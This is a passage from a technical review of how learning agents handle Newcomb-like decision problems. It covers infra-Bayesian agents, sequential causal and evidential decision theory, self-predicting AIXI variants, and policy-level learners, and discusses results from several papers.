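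In this game the agent does better if it never settles on a policy. These agents can settle only on a ratifiable policy, and the only one here is to play each move a third of the time, which loses 3 a round on average. That is the worst policy, because wins and losses are equally likely under every policy and this one produces the fewest draws. An agent that plays one move 99 per cent of the time loses only about 0.09 a round. Whether a policy is ratifiable is therefore a poor guide to how well these agents do.

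### An agent that already knows about the predictor

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, from May 2026, reports a working agent that assigns values to policies. The agent calculates the worst expected payoff that its hypotheses allow for each policy in a finite list, draws an act from the policy with the highest result, and then updates by the infra-Bayesian rule. A set of distributions may be infinite, but the worst case is always at one of its corners, so the program needs to store only the corners.

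In the Newcomb test, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing and the transparent one holds $1. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, a predictor of accuracy a foresees one-boxing with probability

p(2a − 1) + (1 − a).

The expected payoff is $10 times the probability that the opaque box is full, plus $1 times the probability of two-boxing. If the accuracy is 80 per cent, always one-boxing earns $8, always two-boxing earns $3, and doing each half the time earns $5.50. One-boxing is the better policy whenever the accuracy is above 55 per cent. Over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy, the agent chose the best policy and earned its expected payoff. One of Bell and colleagues' agents would learn that two-boxing pays $1 more than one-boxing, and if it settled on a policy, it would two-box and earn $3 at 80 per cent accuracy.

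This shows the program works, but not that an agent can learn to one-box. The programmers gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the prediction depends on its policy, and the paper says that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned". Any agent that used the same formula to compare policies would make the same choice, whether or not it planned for the worst. Each round is a single choice with nothing to observe first, so the test can't include the transparent boxes, where infra-Bayesians have the most trouble. The paper reports the same approach finds the best policy in Death in Damascus, but that result has the same limitation.

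The infra-Bayesian agent does learn in another experiment, where nothing predicts it. It chooses between two slot machines, one of which pays 1 more often than the other. In risky worlds, the machine that pays more often also occasionally costs 1,000. The agent learns the odds from experience but doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, its catastrophe rate was 4 per cent, against 65 per cent for a Bayesian agent that started out believing only 1 per cent were. A Bayesian agent with the right starting belief did just as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99 per cent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution cost it a median of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that knew how rare risky worlds were.

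### Planning with beliefs about one's later acts

A learner that plans several steps ahead also needs beliefs about what it will do later. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) considers an agent whose model of the world includes probabilities for its own future acts. A hidden state, such as whether a box is full, may influence both those acts and what the agent observes. The model has to give every act a nonzero probability, because otherwise the agent couldn't treat the act as evidence. The agent is therefore never certain what it will do, even if it follows a fixed rule.

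EDT extends to such an agent in two ways. An action-evidential agent treats only its next act as evidence about the hidden state, while a policy-evidential agent treats its whole plan as evidence. CDT extends in only one way because the agent evaluates its acts as if they were set from outside, so neither a single act nor a whole plan gives it evidence about the hidden state.

The versions disagree in three longer problems.

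| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb with a contract | refuses it, takes one box | refuses it, takes one box | signs it, takes one box |
| Newcomb with a chance to look first | doesn't look, takes one box | doesn't look, takes one box | doesn't mind, takes both |
| A parasite and a doctor | sees the doctor | doesn't see the doctor | sees the doctor |

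The contract costs $300,000 and commits the agent to pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. If the agent signs before the prediction, the predictor will expect it to take one box. A causal agent expects to end up with $700,000 if it signs. Without the contract, it would take both boxes and expect $501,000 if it thought the opaque box equally likely to be full or empty. An evidential agent expects $990,000 without the contract.

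An evidential agent avoids looking into the box because it knows it would take both boxes after looking. The policy-evidential agent values the plan "look, and take one box whatever you see" at $990,000, but rejects it because it wouldn't carry it out. Treating a whole plan as evidence therefore differs from policy choice, under which the agent would carry the plan out.

In the third problem, half of all agents have a parasite that makes them fond of cats. Having a doctor remove it lowers utility by 4, and untreated illness lowers it by 10. An agent that skips the doctor may meet a kitten, and infected agents are more likely to stroke it. Everitt and colleagues calculate that skipping the doctor and not stroking the kitten is worth about −4.3 to the action-evidential agent and about −3.5 to the policy-evidential agent, so only the policy-evidential agent prefers this plan to seeing the doctor.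 They explain that the policy-evidential agent takes its plan not to stroke kittens as a sign that it is healthy.

A small change to the model would remove this last disagreement. A plan must specify what the agent does after falling ill without meeting a kitten, although nothing depends on that act by then, and the model gives the act a probability of one half. This halves the weight of the cases in which the agent falls ill early. If the agent had only one possible act at that point, the policy-evidential agent would value the plan at about −5.1 and would see the doctor too.

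Everitt and colleagues also identify a difficulty for causal agents that learn. One can replace a model's hidden state with chance without changing the probability of any sequence of acts and observations. The evidential agents choose as before, but the causal agent now makes the same choices as the action-evidential one. Since both models fit every possible record equally well, a causal agent can't tell from its record alone which model to use. Everitt and colleagues say there is still no general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state.

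### Universal learners that predict themselves

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, is an idealised agent that considers every environment a program could produce, gives more weight to simpler ones, and plans the best response. No real computer can run it. It also treats its own policy as outside the world, so several researchers have modified it so that it predicts its own actions.

Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed one such agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. As *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains, Self-AIXI considers many policies it might have and gives more weight to those that predict its acts well. It estimates what would happen if it took a certain act now and then behaved as it predicts it will, rather than planning a whole course of action.

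A learning agent can go wrong when it never tests a prediction about its own behavior. Suppose a corridor leads to a $10 note, and the agent wrongly predicts that it would walk past the note. The corridor then looks worthless, so the agent stays out and never learns that it would have picked up the money.

Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI eventually acts as well as AIXI. But Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found gaps in the argument. Catt and colleagues assumed that the agent's actual policy is among those it considers, but didn't give a set of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues supply one using reflective oracles, which can answer questions about programs that consult them. The argument also requires the agent to be "reasonable off-policy", a technical condition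 on situations that its own policy wouldn't lead to. Wyeth and colleagues don't address this condition, and they say nobody has shown that it holds for any combination of policies and environments.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) avoids the unproved assumptions by making Self-AIXI occasionally act at random. The agent then performs within a small margin of the best possible in the long run. In the corridor example, it would sometimes go in and learn what it does there.

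Self-AIXI normally treats its latest action as evidence, as EDT does. Wyeth and colleagues note that one formula in the 2023 paper omits this update, probably by mistake. An agent built from that formula would reason more like a causal decision theorist about its next step.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a simpler design called Joint AIXI, which uses one universal distribution to predict its actions and observations together. Its actions are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so it is not guaranteed to predict them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore ask what it would learn about its environment if an adversary chose its actions.

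Joint AIXI can fail to learn even an environment that returns a 1 whenever the agent outputs 1 and a 0 whenever it outputs 0. For some sequences of acts, it never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will match its act. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem. Joint AIXI can also avoid it in any deterministic, computable environment by rescaling its predictions at each step so that they sum to 1. It is unknown whether rescaling helps when the environment involves chance, or whether Joint AIXI would ever choose one of the problematic sequences itself.

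*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) assumes much more accurate self-prediction. Each agent has hypotheses about whole universes that contain the agent itself, and assigns nonzero probability to the true one. Its predictions of its own actions and of everything else then converge to the truth along the history that actually happens.

It is hard to construct a set of hypotheses that meets this assumption. If the other agents don't consider an agent's best policy, one can add it to their hypotheses. But this changes what they believe and therefore what they do, so the agent may now have a different best policy, which they don't consider either. Wyeth and colleagues solve this problem for agents that treat themselves as separate from their environment, and Meulemans and colleagues solve it for agents that include themselves in their hypotheses.

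When they play against others like themselves, Wyeth and colleagues' agents approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain by changing its strategy alone, so they defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. But an agent of the kind Meulemans and colleagues describe can cooperate with its twin, because its own action is evidence of what the twin will do.

This evidence can disappear as the agent learns about itself. Suppose the twins share a policy of cooperating 90 per cent of the time but make their random choices separately. Once an agent knows this policy exactly, its act is no longer evidence of what its twin will do, and EDT recommends defection too. EDT can still recommend cooperation if the agent remains unsure of its policy, or if the twins are bound to do the same thing.

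Agents that accurately predict what happens can also be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a "subjective" equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs. In such an equilibrium, twins could both defect forever because each believes that the other would respond to cooperation with defection. Because neither ever cooperates, neither would see evidence against this belief, as in the five-and-ten problem. The agents approach an equilibrium based on their true similarity only under further conditions.

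### Learning which policy pays

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that two-boxes after long experience has read its rewards correctly. Given its policy at any time, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing, and a causal decision theorist would say that the agent has learned the right lesson. But the same rewards also show that the agent did better when it was more inclined to one-box. It earns 9.5 a round in a month when it one-boxes 90 per cent of the time, but only 5.5 when it one-boxes 10 per cent of the time. The agent misses this because it records its rewards by act and not by policy.

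Bell and colleagues cite Albert and Heiner (2001) and Oesterheld (2018) on learners that assign values directly to policies. Such learners usually come to prefer whichever policy earns the most among those they consider. They don't need to be told that a predictor exists, but they do need to keep each policy long enough for the predictor to respond to it. This can take a very long time because there can be so many policies. Ten possible observations and two acts give 1,024 policies, even without randomising.

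In a repeated counterfactual mugging, a learner that assigns values to acts finds that paying after tails always leaves it $100 poorer, so it stops paying, and the predictor stops rewarding it on heads. A learner that instead tries each policy over many tosses finds that paying earns more on average. With repetition, it can also learn to leave the visible $1,000 in the transparent Newcomb problem, even if the predictor never errs, because the million appears only while it has that policy.

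Neither learner can use this method when the problem arises only once. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller whom the driver leaves in the desert can't try being more trustworthy next time. To choose her policy based on what the driver will predict, she must already believe that he can predict her, either from experience of similar cases or because she started with a model that includes him.
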